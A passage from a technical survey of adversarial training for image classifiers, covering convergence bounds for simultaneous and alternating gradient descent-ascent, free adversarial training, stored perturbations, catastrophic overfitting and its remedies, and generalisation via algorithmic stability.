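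An ascent step of size 1/L brings the perturbation closer to the old target. On average, the squared distance afterwards is at most

(1 − 1/κ)d + σ²/(L²M).

Then the target moves because the weights have changed from w to w′. Allowing for this uses up half of the contraction, and the new squared distance d′ satisfies, on average,

d′ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))d + 2κ³‖w′ − w‖² + σ²/(L²M).

Two of the three factors of κ come from the speed of the target, and the third from combining its movement with the existing error. The weight step has length a‖g‖, where g estimates ∇_w f, and ∇_w f differs from ∇φ by at most L√d. Substituting gives

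d′ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³L²a²)d + 4κ³a²‖∇φ(w)‖² + noise.

The distance contracts only if 4κ³L²a² is less than 1/(2κ), which requires a to be less than about 1/(2.8κ²L). The κ² in the step-size ratio comes from this condition.

The other half of the proof treats the weight update as inexact gradient descent on φ. The gradient of φ changes at a rate of at most 2κL, so on average

φ(w′) ≤ φ(w) − (7a/16)‖∇φ(w)‖² + (9a/16)L²d + κLa²σ²/M.

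A single update can raise φ if d is large. Over the whole run, however, the bound on d makes the total damage from poor perturbations small. Apart from noise and the initial distance, it costs at most 9a/256 for each unit of squared gradient, while the progress term is worth 7a/16, or 112a/256. The remaining 103a/256 is enough for convergence. Over T updates, the average of ‖∇φ‖² is at most about

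(128κ²LΔ + 5κL²D²)/T + 24κσ²/M.

The last term is the reason for the large batches. Every ascent step adds noise of size σ²/(L²M) to the squared distance, and the contraction removes only a fraction of order 1/κ of what has accumulated. The perturbation therefore keeps fluctuating around its target at a squared distance of order κσ²/(L²M), which causes an error of order κσ²/M in the estimate of the weight gradient ∇φ. Longer training does not reduce this error as long as the ascent step stays at 1/L, even though the noise in the attacker's gradient of f averages to zero.

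Smaller steps can replace the large batches, but they raise the count. Lin and colleagues report that it becomes κ³/ε⁵ for M = 1, and Sebbouh and colleagues later prove the same rate for their randomised method. In the journal version, Lin and colleagues say that other single-loop algorithms have reached 1/ε⁴ but that SGDA has not.

### Where the proof uses unbiased gradients

The assumption that gradients are unbiased for f removes a cross term, meaning a product of the noise with something else, at three places:

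- In the descent inequality, the average of g · ∇φ becomes ∇_w f · ∇φ.
- In the average of ‖g‖², the product of the noise with ∇_w f vanishes, which leaves ‖∇_w f‖² plus the variance.
- In the ascent step, the product of the noise with δ − δ* vanishes, so the noise adds only its variance to the squared distance.

The proof accounts for the difference between ∇_w f and ∇φ separately, through d, so it never requires g to be an unbiased estimate of ∇φ.

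Each cancellation requires the other factor in the product to be fixed before the random draw. Simultaneous updates always satisfy this condition. Alternating updates generally need a fresh sample for the second step to satisfy it, and Boţ and Böhm draw one.

Now suppose the gradient estimates for f have bias of at most β in the weights and β′ in the perturbation. The bias in the weight gradient adds a term of order β to the bias floor, which the error from an unfinished attack also raises.

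Bias in the attacker's gradient does more damage than bias in the trainer's. An ascent step of size 1/L multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 − 1/κ, but the bias can push the perturbation away by β′/L each time. These effects balance at a distance of κβ′/L, where the weight gradient can be wrong by κβ′. The floor on ‖∇φ‖ is therefore of order β + κβ′. Errors in either gradient moved the solution equally far in Boţ and Böhm's two-variable game, where κ was 1. With κ = 100, a small bias in the attacker's gradient could matter 100 times as much as the same bias in the trainer's.

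### Alternating updates have the same bound

Boţ and Böhm prove a matching theorem for the one-step alternating method. Like Lin and colleagues, they use an ascent step of 1/L and a batch size of order κσ²/ε². Their weight step, 1/(4(κ + 1)²L), is four times as large as that of Lin and colleagues, but the gradient count has the same order, κ³/ε⁴. Under strong concavity, their theorem doesn't need a bounded set of perturbations, and the initial distance from the best perturbation replaces the diameter D.

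Alternating updates give a slightly smaller error term in the proof. In the simultaneous method, the perturbation contracts towards the old target, and the target's movement is then added in full to the error. In the alternating method, the ascent step already uses the new weights, so the perturbation contracts towards the new target. The contraction therefore reduces both the existing error and the error from the target's movement, which multiplies the movement term by a factor slightly below 1. For κ = 100 the reduction is about 2%, which is negligible once absorbed into the constants.

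Boţ and Böhm admit that their bounds "do not explain theoretically the benefit of the alternating version". The bounds for the two methods have the same order, but they are only upper limits on the worst case, so the methods may still differ in speed. Alternating updates are provably faster for strongly convex, strongly concave games, but the proofs use curvature in the weights that a neural network's loss does not have.

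### A random number of ascent steps

Most trainers use epoch SGDA, which takes a fixed number of ascent steps per descent step. Sebbouh and colleagues (2021) knew of no proof that it converges under the same conditions as SGDA and SGDmax, so they studied a randomised version instead. At each iteration, the algorithm takes a descent step on the weights with probability p, and otherwise takes an ascent step on the perturbation. The average number of ascent steps per descent step is 1/p − 1, so p = 0.25 corresponds to epoch SGDA with three ascent steps.

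Randomising the loop's length makes every iteration statistically alike, so the proof can track one quantity, the excess of φ over its minimum plus a multiple of d, from one iteration to the next. In a toy comparison, fixed and random loops with the same average length performed similarly.

With exact gradients, the count stays at κ²/ε² for every p between 1/κ and 1/2. For κ = 100, the trainer can take from 1 to 99 ascent steps per descent step without changing the order of the bound. Longer loops don't change the order because they allow larger weight steps, roughly in proportion to 1/p. With this κ, the formula of Sebbouh and colleagues allows a weight step about 89 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. Weight updates are 50 times rarer at p = 0.01, so the total weight step length allowed per iteration is a little under twice as large.

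The test on MNIST used γ = 1.3, following Sinha and colleagues, and measured the training loss φ directly. With a step size of 0.3 for the weights, optimisation was faster with three ascent steps per descent step (p = 0.25) than with equal numbers of each. At p = 0.5 or above, step sizes larger than 0.25 for the weights made training diverge or gave poor validation accuracy. At p = 0.1, training was slow because the weights changed too rarely, and a larger step size made it diverge. The best ratio of ascent to descent steps depends on the problem. On a task that matched two sets of single-cell measurements, the method became faster as p rose to 0.95, or about 19 descent steps per ascent step.

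Liu and colleagues replace strong concavity with a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the attacker, which requires

‖∇_δ f(w, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(w) − f(w, δ)).

This condition allows several equally bad perturbations, but requires any perturbation with zero gradient to be a global maximum. Attacks on neural networks come closer to satisfying it than strong concavity, since Mądry and colleagues found many perturbations that were far apart but had similar losses. However, similar losses need not be equal, and even one local maximum below the global maximum violates the condition.

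Under this condition, Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest squared gradient so far goes to zero with probability 1, for both φ and f. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The perturbation step must be at least 18κ²p/(1 − p) times the weight step, so the weight steps can again be larger when descent is rarer. Steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√k, where k is the iteration number, give a rate close to 1/√k. Sebbouh and colleagues had proved a rate close to k^(−2/5) under strong concavity.

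Liu and colleagues also say that the randomised method is at least as fast as SGDA in experiments. Their SGDA pseudocode is one-step alternating, so the comparison is not evidence about simultaneous updates.

### When the price is too low

If γ is too small for strong concavity but the inner problem is still concave, there may be many best perturbations, and the set can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. The distance d is then no longer useful, so Lin and colleagues instead track the shortfall φ(w) − f(w, δ) over blocks of iterations short enough for the weights to stay nearly constant.

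The worst-case loss φ can now have kinks, so the convergence target changes too. For φ(w) = |w|, the slope has size 1 everywhere except at the solution, so requiring a small gradient would be too strict. The proofs instead use the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ. If that gradient has size at most ε at w, then φ has a generalised gradient of size at most ε at some point within ε/(2L) of w.

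The bounds become much worse. Simultaneous SGDA needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ exact gradients or 1/ε⁸ stochastic ones, with a step-size ratio of order 1/ε⁴. Boţ and Böhm prove the same orders for alternating updates. A batch size of 1 is enough in both theorems because the ascent step shrinks with ε².

In the concave case, the proof also contains a cross term that unbiasedness does not remove. Boţ and Böhm point out that this term is the product of the attacker's noise and the perturbation's latest update, which depends on the same noise. They bound it by the variance times the ascent step size, plus a term that the rest of the proof absorbs. A small step size then controls the variance term.

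The journal version by Lin and colleagues extends the theory to non-smooth losses, with ReLU networks as part of the motivation. The theory still requires the loss to be concave in the perturbation, which the upward kinks of a ReLU network violate. The paper cites a result that deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard in general when the inner problem is not concave.

### Small batches and separate perturbations

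The theorems fit image training less well than one might expect from the penalty. The joint loss f averages over n examples, so each example's perturbation has weight 1/n, and the curvature of f in that perturbation is only μ/n. If κ is L/μ for a single example, it can be as large as nL/μ for the whole dataset.

Rescaling the perturbations removes the factor n when gradients are computed over the full dataset, but with small batches it moves the factor into the sampling variance. The underlying problem is that each batch updates only its own perturbations, while the weights change at every batch, so all the other perturbations become out of date.

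Sebbouh and colleagues prove a better bound, κ²/ε⁴ without large batches, for cases where the attacker's sampling noise disappears at the worst perturbations. The noise disappears here because every example's own attack gradient is zero at those perturbations. Strictly, though, this setting doesn't satisfy their assumption that the loss on each example is strongly concave in all the perturbations together, because each loss depends only on its own example's perturbation.

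A multi-step attack avoids the problem by solving each sampled example's inner problem before using it. The bound of Wang and colleagues for unfinished attacks then applies with the single-example κ. It implies on the order of κ/ε⁴ weight updates, and with plain gradient ascent each update needs about κ ascent steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The total is of order κ²/ε⁴, up to the same factor, with no dependence on n and no need for large batches. In theory, multi-step attacks are therefore the better choice for separate perturbations and small batches.

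### Image experiments

The experiments favour one-step methods more than this calculation does. Lin and colleagues compared SGDA with a method that takes 20 ascent steps per weight update, training convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For the same training time, SGDA had higher test accuracy on all three datasets, with the largest advantage on CIFAR-10.

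The baseline may have been weak. Both methods used an ascent step of 0.001. If these were plain gradient steps and the penalty supplied most of the curvature, 20 of them would cover only about 2% of the distance to the best perturbation at γ = 0.4, and 5% at γ = 1.3. The baseline's attacks would then have stopped far from the best perturbation, unless it kept its perturbations between visits to an image. The baseline's weight step was 0.001 and SGDA's was 0.00005. SGDA's ascent step was thus 20 times its weight step, below the minimum ratio of 64 that the theorem's settings imply even for κ = 1.

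Boţ and Böhm compared simultaneous, alternating and multi-step updates on the same three datasets, averaging over five random seeds. They report accuracy only on attacked images, because robust training had little effect on accuracy on clean ones. Alternating updates consistently did better than simultaneous ones. A multi-step method with about 15 ascent steps did slightly better still, but took about eight times as long as the alternating method. This ratio matches the gradient counts, since 15 ascent steps and one descent step need 16 gradients, while the alternating method needs two.

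Boţ and Böhm say that the advantage of alternating over simultaneous updates requires no extra computation. This is true if computation is measured by the number of gradients. But an implementation that computes both gradients of a simultaneous update in one backward pass would take less time per update, so the two methods could be closer when compared at equal running time.

The two sets of experiments are also hard to compare. Lin and colleagues give γ as 0.4 and 1.3, while Boţ and Böhm set 1/γ to 0.4 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1.3 for MNIST. Lin and colleagues describe 0.4 as the setting for small perturbations and 1.3 as the setting for large ones. A larger γ means smaller perturbations, so their description fits 1/γ better. If they did mean 1/γ, the 20-step attacks would still close only about 3% to 10% of the distance.

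Neither theorem covers the method that Boţ and Böhm ran, because they trained the weights with Adam. Adam rescales each coordinate using past gradients, so its average step is generally not proportional to the gradient of f. The choice of optimiser may matter in practice, since Lin and colleagues later found that, on small generative networks, plain SGDA did better than Adam when the generator was linear but worse when it was a neural network.

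The order of updates matters more on images than in the two-variable games. Boţ and Böhm explain that both one-step methods keep each image's perturbation from the previous epoch and improve it by one step. The alternating method uses the improved perturbation immediately, while the simultaneous method saves it for the next epoch. This implies that the alternating method updates the perturbation before the weights, whereas their theorem updates the weights first. With small batches the two orders are no longer equivalent, because updating the weights first would mean computing each weight gradient at a perturbation from the previous epoch, as in the simultaneous method.

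## Free adversarial training and stored perturbations

The one-step methods in Boţ and Böhm's image experiments store a perturbation for every training image. Free adversarial training, the best-known simultaneous method for images, stores only enough perturbations for one batch and reuses them for the next batch. Shafahi and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to make robust training take about as much computation as ordinary training.

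### The algorithm line by line

```
δ ← 0                                  (once, before training)
for each batch B:
    repeat m times:
        p ← average weight gradient over B at (w, δ)
        q ← input gradients over B at (w, δ)
        w ← w − a · p
        δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(q), −ε, ε)
```

Here δ holds one perturbation for each position in the batch. One backward pass computes both p and q before either variable is updated, so both gradients are evaluated at the old pair and the updates are simultaneous. The order of the last two lines does not matter, and Wong and colleagues reverse it.

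The algorithm replays each batch m times because a single ascent step would give a weak attack. To keep the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, it divides the number of passes through the data by m. With m = 4, for example, 23 passes through ImageNet give as many updates as 92 epochs of ordinary training. Each batch gets m ascent steps, but the last step comes after the last weight gradient, so it affects only the next batch.

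Replaying also changes the gradient noise. Only the first of the m weight gradients comes from a fresh random draw, so the later ones are biased estimates of the full-dataset gradient, given what the algorithm has already computed. If the weight steps are small, eight replays move the weights by about eight times one noisy gradient, and the noise has variance 64σ² (in units of the squared step size), compared with 8σ² for eight fresh batches. Shafahi and colleagues found that replay slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary training. Even with m = 16, networks trained with replay but without attacks classified clean images more accurately than networks trained on 7-step attacks.

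### What the next batch inherits

The algorithm never resets δ, so the first image in a new batch starts with the perturbation made for the first image in the previous batch. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out that such perturbations do not correspond to the new images. On the first replay, the weight gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss when inherited perturbations are paired with images at random.

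A conference reviewer of the paper by Shafahi and colleagues objected that this choice was unjustified, and asked whether it pushes the attack towards a universal perturbation, one that works on every image. With m = 1 it might, since each position in δ would take every step on a different image. With larger m, the effect of the inherited value soon fades, because two steps of size ε cross the whole range from −ε to ε. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign for both steps, the third weight update no longer depends on the inherited value. That value then affects a quarter of the weight updates at m = 8 and all of them at m = 2.

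Wong and colleagues separately tested the effect of starting from the previous batch's perturbation, in training with a one-step attack and no replays. This gave 42.37% accuracy under a 50-step attack, compared with 44.01% when starting from a random point and 0.00% when starting from zero. A nonzero start evidently matters, but it does not have to come from the previous batch.

### Accuracy and time, then and now

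The table shows the 2019 results of Shafahi and colleagues, with accuracy in per cent under a 20-step attack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 | 69.20 | 15.37 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 | 65.28 | 20.64 | 767 |
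| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 | 62.13 | 25.88 | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 | 59.27 | 25.15 | 776 |
| Projected gradient, 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 | 59.87 | 22.76 | 5,157 |

With m = 8, free training matched or beat training on 7-step attacks in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, it did worse than training on 2-step attacks, with 31.88% accuracy under a 50-step attack compared with 36.35%, but it took 3,016 minutes instead of 10,435.

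Free training lost its speed advantage over 7-step training once both used cyclic learning rates and half-precision arithmetic. Wong and colleagues added these to several methods and measured how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Free training took 17.44 minutes and 7-step training took 17.49, because free training needed 80 epochs and 7-step training needed only ten. Training with one-step attacks from a random start took 6.34 minutes.

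Free training is now well behind the best fast methods in robustness. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network for 100 epochs with each of more than twenty methods and tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, free training scored 44.34%, while projected gradient training with averaged weights scored 50.49% and several one-step methods scored within a point of that. Free training is still used when many models must be trained with little compute. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used it to train 36 image classifiers of different designs.

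### Keeping each image's perturbation

A perturbation is more useful if it is reused on the same image. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes ATTA, which stores each image's perturbation and resumes the attack from there in the next epoch. Each time an image is used, ATTA takes one or more ascent steps on its perturbation and then updates the weights at the new perturbation. With one ascent step, this is the one-step alternating method.

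Resuming an attack helps only if old perturbations still work on the new weights. Zheng and colleagues attacked saved networks from each of the three preceding epochs and tested the resulting perturbations on the current network. Both their measures of transferability stayed above 0.93, where 1 means no loss of strength. On CIFAR-10, resuming the attack for one step per epoch over ten epochs reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step attack.

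Training usually applies random crops and flips to images, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image in the next epoch. ATTA therefore reverses the crop and flip on each perturbation before storing it. Without this correction, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. ATTA also restarts all perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because the weights change so much early in training that the first perturbations become useless.

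In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, one-step ATTA took 134 minutes, while ordinary training on 10-step attacks took 2,027 minutes and reached only 47.07%. Stored perturbations explain only part of this 15-fold speed-up. Ten-step ATTA needs as many gradients per update as ordinary training but took only 690 minutes, so a factor of about three must come from something other than fewer gradients per update, such as ATTA's schedule of just 40 epochs. The remaining factor of five is close to the ratio of gradients per update between ten-step and one-step ATTA, which is eleven to two.

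Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, add a separate step size for each image and call the result ATAS. The step for image i is

αᵢ = γ / (c + √vᵢ),

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared length of its input gradient, and γ and c are constants. Images with large gradients get small steps. The attack computes these gradients anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no time. The table gives their results under AutoAttack.

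| Training | CIFAR-10, wide network | Hours | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 51.27 | 8.49 | not run | not run |
| Free | 41.19 | 2.31 | 40.80 | 108.3 |
| One step, random start | 0.00 | 1.67 | 43.58 | 115.0 |
| ATTA | 46.84 | 1.70 | 45.00 | 111.7 |
| ATAS | 48.72 | 1.63 | 46.01 | 120.4 |

Here ATTA is five times as fast as 10-step training. It is also less robust, unlike in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Stored perturbations save time, but they do not generally produce a stronger attack than a fresh 10-step one.

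Stored perturbations also take up memory. At four bytes per value, they need about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, but full-size perturbations for 1.2 million ImageNet images would need about 720 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues reduce this to about 15 gigabytes by shrinking the perturbations from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32 for storage and enlarging them again for use.

### Updating one block at a time

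Huang and colleagues object to describing adversarial training as SGDA. They argue that SGDA updates every coordinate of the maximising variable at each iteration, whereas adversarial training updates only the perturbations for the images in the current batch. They call the latter stochastic block coordinate ascent.

The description is accurate, but a block update can also be an unbiased SGDA step. Let a batch B contain b of the n examples, drawn uniformly, and define an estimate G of the gradient with respect to all n perturbations:

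Gᵢ = (n/b) ∇_δᵢ f if i is in B, and Gᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Example i is in the batch with probability b/n, so

E[Gᵢ] = (b/n)(n/b) ∇_δᵢ f = ∇_δᵢ f.

The estimate is therefore unbiased for the full gradient of the joint loss. Nobody even has to multiply by n/b, because the batch loss averages over b examples instead of n and its gradient already contains the factor. (Signed steps discard the scale, but each image's own attack gradient has no sampling noise, so the average signed block step is b/n times the full signed step.)

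Zeroing most blocks increases the variance of G. If all the examples' gradients have the same length, this variance is n/b − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, or about 390 times for CIFAR-10 with n = 50,000 and b = 128.

ATTA computes its weight gradient using perturbations that have just taken a step, while most stored perturbations have not. If examples are drawn uniformly, this gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of f after updating all n perturbations at the current weights. It is generally a biased estimate of the gradient at the stored perturbations, but this bias helps training because updated perturbations are usually closer to the worst ones.

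### Stale perturbations

With these numbers, a pass through the data takes 391 batches, so each perturbation is updated once every 391 weight updates on average. Shuffling makes this interval vary from 1 to 781 weight updates. The perturbations can therefore be badly out of date even when the sampling is unbiased.

Boţ and Böhm's two-variable game can be used to separate the two problems. Suppose 391 identical copies of the game share the weight x, but each has its own perturbation y, and the copies are visited in turn. At each visit, that copy's y takes an ascent step of 0.5, then x takes a descent step of size a using that y. Because the copies are identical, the choice of copy introduces error only through the age of its perturbation.

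With a single copy, this method converges for every a below 2. With N copies, the growth factors z satisfy

(z − 1)(zᴺ − 0.5) + a/4 = 0,

and for N = 391 all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value only if a is below about 0.0093. Staleness alone therefore reduces the largest usable weight step by a factor of more than 200. If the attack instead restarts from zero and takes ten steps at every visit, the method converges for every a below about 4, however many copies there are.

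Stale perturbations seem to harm neural network training much less than they harm this game, judging by the transferability Zheng and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that many pixels of a worst-case perturbation sit at the limit ±ε and stay there when the weights change slightly. The need for periodic restarts shows that staleness still matters when the weights change quickly.

Huang and colleagues prove convergence bounds for block updates when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in each input. For a fixed step size, their bound on the average gap after T single-example updates has no term for perturbations that are rarely updated. As printed, the bound cannot hold for short runs. Suppose the loss on example i is δᵢ, with δᵢ between −1 and 1, and all 10,000 perturbations start at −1. After 2,500 updates, the bound on the average gap is 0.04. But at least 7,500 perturbations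 are still at −1, so the average loss is at most −0.5 and the gap is at least 1.5.

### How one-step training collapses

Restarting an attack for every batch takes the least computation with a one-step attack, but training on one-step attacks can fail suddenly. Within a couple of epochs, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

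The attack fails when the loss curves between the starting point and the end of the step. Suppose the loss at a fraction t of the full step is 4t(1 − t). The gradient at t = 0 correctly points forward, but the full step lands at t = 1, where the loss is 0, and misses the maximum loss of 1 at t = 1/2. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this kind of pattern in a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255, which resisted one-step attacks of size 6/255 but not ones of size 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network learns to resist perturbations of particular sizes. The weight gradient at a signed attack is usually the exact gradient of the attacked loss, so training can lower that loss while the worst-case loss rises.

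Measurements in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) fit this explanation. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two saved copies, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%.

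Step size has a large effect. With a random start between −ε and ε and a signed step of size α, the fraction of pixels that end at the limit is α/(2ε), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows this fraction alongside the CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues for ε = 8/255.

| Step size | Pixels at the limit | Accuracy under a 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50% | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 62.5% | 46.06% |
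| 16/255 | 100% | 0.00% |

A larger step makes the attack stronger, but too large a step removes the variation that the random start provided. Wong and colleagues report that all step sizes above 11/255 led to collapse. They suggest that attacks starting from zero fail because pixels change only by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network never trains on values in between. That can't be the whole explanation, because free training, as written, also starts from zero and takes steps of exactly ε. Its perturbations therefore take only the same three values, yet it reached 46.18% in the same tests. A better explanation may be that the inherited perturbation varies how far each pixel moves in the direction of its current gradient.

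Collapse depends on the training images as well as the step size. Huang and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the size of their input gradients. As they increased the step size, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first, so ATAS gives such images smaller steps. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger pattern in its inputs.

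### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues tested one training batch with a 5-step attack after each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped sharply. This recovered 38.86% accuracy for attacks starting from zero, but it ended training before the network had finished learning.

Other remedies change the attack or add a penalty. N-FGSM draws its random start from a wider range than the attack allows. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, because one attack step is enough if the gradient keeps its direction. FGSM-PGI, introduced in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starts the next attack from stored perturbations, which can come from the previous batch, the previous epoch, or a running combination of all earlier epochs.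 LIET removes label information during training.

The table shows Pan and Yao's accuracy figures under AutoAttack, along with training time on CIFAR-10 and peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34 | 33 | 13.51 | 4.57 |
| One step, no random start | 37.28 | 33 | 14.87 | 4.56 |
| One step, random start | 43.09 | 32 | 16.33 | 4.56 |
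| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 32 | 18.79 | 4.56 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 94 | 17.87 | 6.76 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 44 | 19.55 | 18.57 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 43 | 19.88 | 4.61 |
| Projected gradient, averaged weights | 50.49 | 117 | 19.77 | 4.56 |

Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under a 10-step attack, so a run that collapses late can still get a respectable score. N-FGSM gains almost five points over a plain random start without extra computation. GradAlign does about as well on CIFAR-10 but takes nearly three times as long, because its penalty requires second derivatives. Stored perturbations save time but quadruple the memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

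A remedy that works on these datasets may fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, kept 35.54% with the same settings that they used on every other dataset. SORA estimates how sharply the loss bends and adjusts the attack's step to match. If g is the input gradient at the start of a step of size α, p is its sign and g′ is the input gradient at the end, the best step for a quadratic loss is

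α* = α / (1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁).

In the example with loss 4t(1 − t), g = 4 and g′ = −4, so the formula gives α* = 1/2, where the loss is highest. As in free training, the weight update's backward pass supplies g′ with almost no extra computation. But g′ is computed too late to change the current attack, so SORA uses a running average from earlier batches, with a fixed constant in place of α. It then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. On CIFAR-10 the estimated step stayed at its upper limit almost throughout, so the adjustment mattered mainly on harder data.

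Pan corrects the weights instead of changing the attack. If validation accuracy under a 10-step attack falls more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. Pan also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The combined method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack, the best figures for a fast method in the comparison. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about two hours for projected gradient training.

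The evidence for the reset is weaker than these scores suggest. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none collapsed with it, but the reset happened in only one of the four runs that used it. In that run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of eight points but 7.94% with a threshold of ten, which triggered the reset one epoch later. The reset also cannot rescue plain one-step training, because the running average eventually loses its robustness there too.

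## Which method generalises better to new data

When one-step training collapses, the network fails under stronger attacks even on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied a different failure, robust overfitting. They found that after a certain point, further training lowers the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. Ordinary deep learning shows surprisingly little of this. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 128/255, stopping early reduced the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%.

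Convergence theorems do not address this problem, because they concern the worst-case loss φ on the training set. Let Φ(w) be the worst-case loss averaged over the whole population of inputs. If each example has its own perturbation, then on average over training sets

Φ(w) − min Φ ≤ (φ(w) − min φ) + (Φ(w) − φ(w)).

The first bracket is the training shortfall and the second is the generalisation gap. A small gap is therefore useful only if the model also fits the training data. In *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) show that the inequality can fail when all the data share one perturbation. In their example the gap is never positive, but the exact solution of the training problem is on average at least 0.02 worse than the best model.

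### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, call an algorithm τ-uniformly stable if such a replacement changes the expected worst-case loss on any test example by at most τ. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most τ.

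The proof compares w, the model trained on the original data, with w′, the model trained after a new draw z replaces example i. Because z and example i come from the same distribution, the loss of w on example i has the same average as the loss of w′ on z. The gap for example i is therefore the average difference between the losses of w and w′ on z, which is at most τ by stability.

The proofs bound τ by comparing two training runs that use the same random draws on datasets differing in one example. With one example per update, each draw picks the differing example with probability 1/n, in which case the two runs may take quite different steps. At every other draw they use the same example, so they move apart only if the update magnifies the existing difference between them.

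An exact attack can magnify a tiny difference between two training runs. Suppose the joint loss is wδ, with δ between −1 and 1, both step sizes are 0.1, and the runs have weights w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. The exact attack returns δ = 1 in the first run and δ = −1 in the second, so one update moves the weights to −0.099 and 0.099, multiplying the distance between them by 99. If both runs instead make a simultaneous update from δ = 0.5, both weights fall by 0.05 and stay 0.002 apart. The perturbations become 0.5001 and 0.4999, so the combined distance in weights and perturbations grows by only 0.5%.

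The jump comes from the kink in the worst-case loss |w|. Xing, Song and Cheng argue in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* that such kinks make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) handle them with an approximate form of smoothness whose error depends on the size of the attack. Cheng and colleagues cite both works for a lower bound with constant step sizes. For some losses that are convex in the weights, the two runs end at least a constant times (√T + T/n) apart after T updates, and more data does not reduce the √T term.

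Simultaneous updates lose much of their advantage in this example if the attacker uses signed steps. The perturbations then move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the next weight update leaves the weights 0.018 apart, nine times the original distance. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting under projected gradient attacks to the sign function for a similar reason.

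This calculation does not require unbiased gradients. If every weight gradient is off by the same constant b, both runs shift equally and the distance between them does not change, but the error worsens the training fit. A bias that varies with the weights can affect stability, and Zeng and colleagues bound its effect in convex-concave games.

### The case for training simultaneously

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) compares SGDA with a method that solves the inner problem exactly before each weight update. The table gives the paper's bounds on the generalisation gap, omitting constants in the last two rows. G bounds the length of the full gradient, and G_w bounds the length of the weight gradient. In the first row, both SGDA steps have size a. In the second, the weight step at update t is c/t and SGDA's perturbation step is r²c/t, with r between 1 and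 κ. In the third, both SGDA steps are at most c/t.

| Joint loss | SGDA | Exact inner solution |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, strongly concave | 2GG_w / ((μ − aL²/2)n) | 2G_w² / (μn) |
| Nonconvex, strongly concave | T^(q/(q+1))/n, q = (r + 1)cL | T^(q/(q+1))/n, q = (κ/2 + 1)cL |
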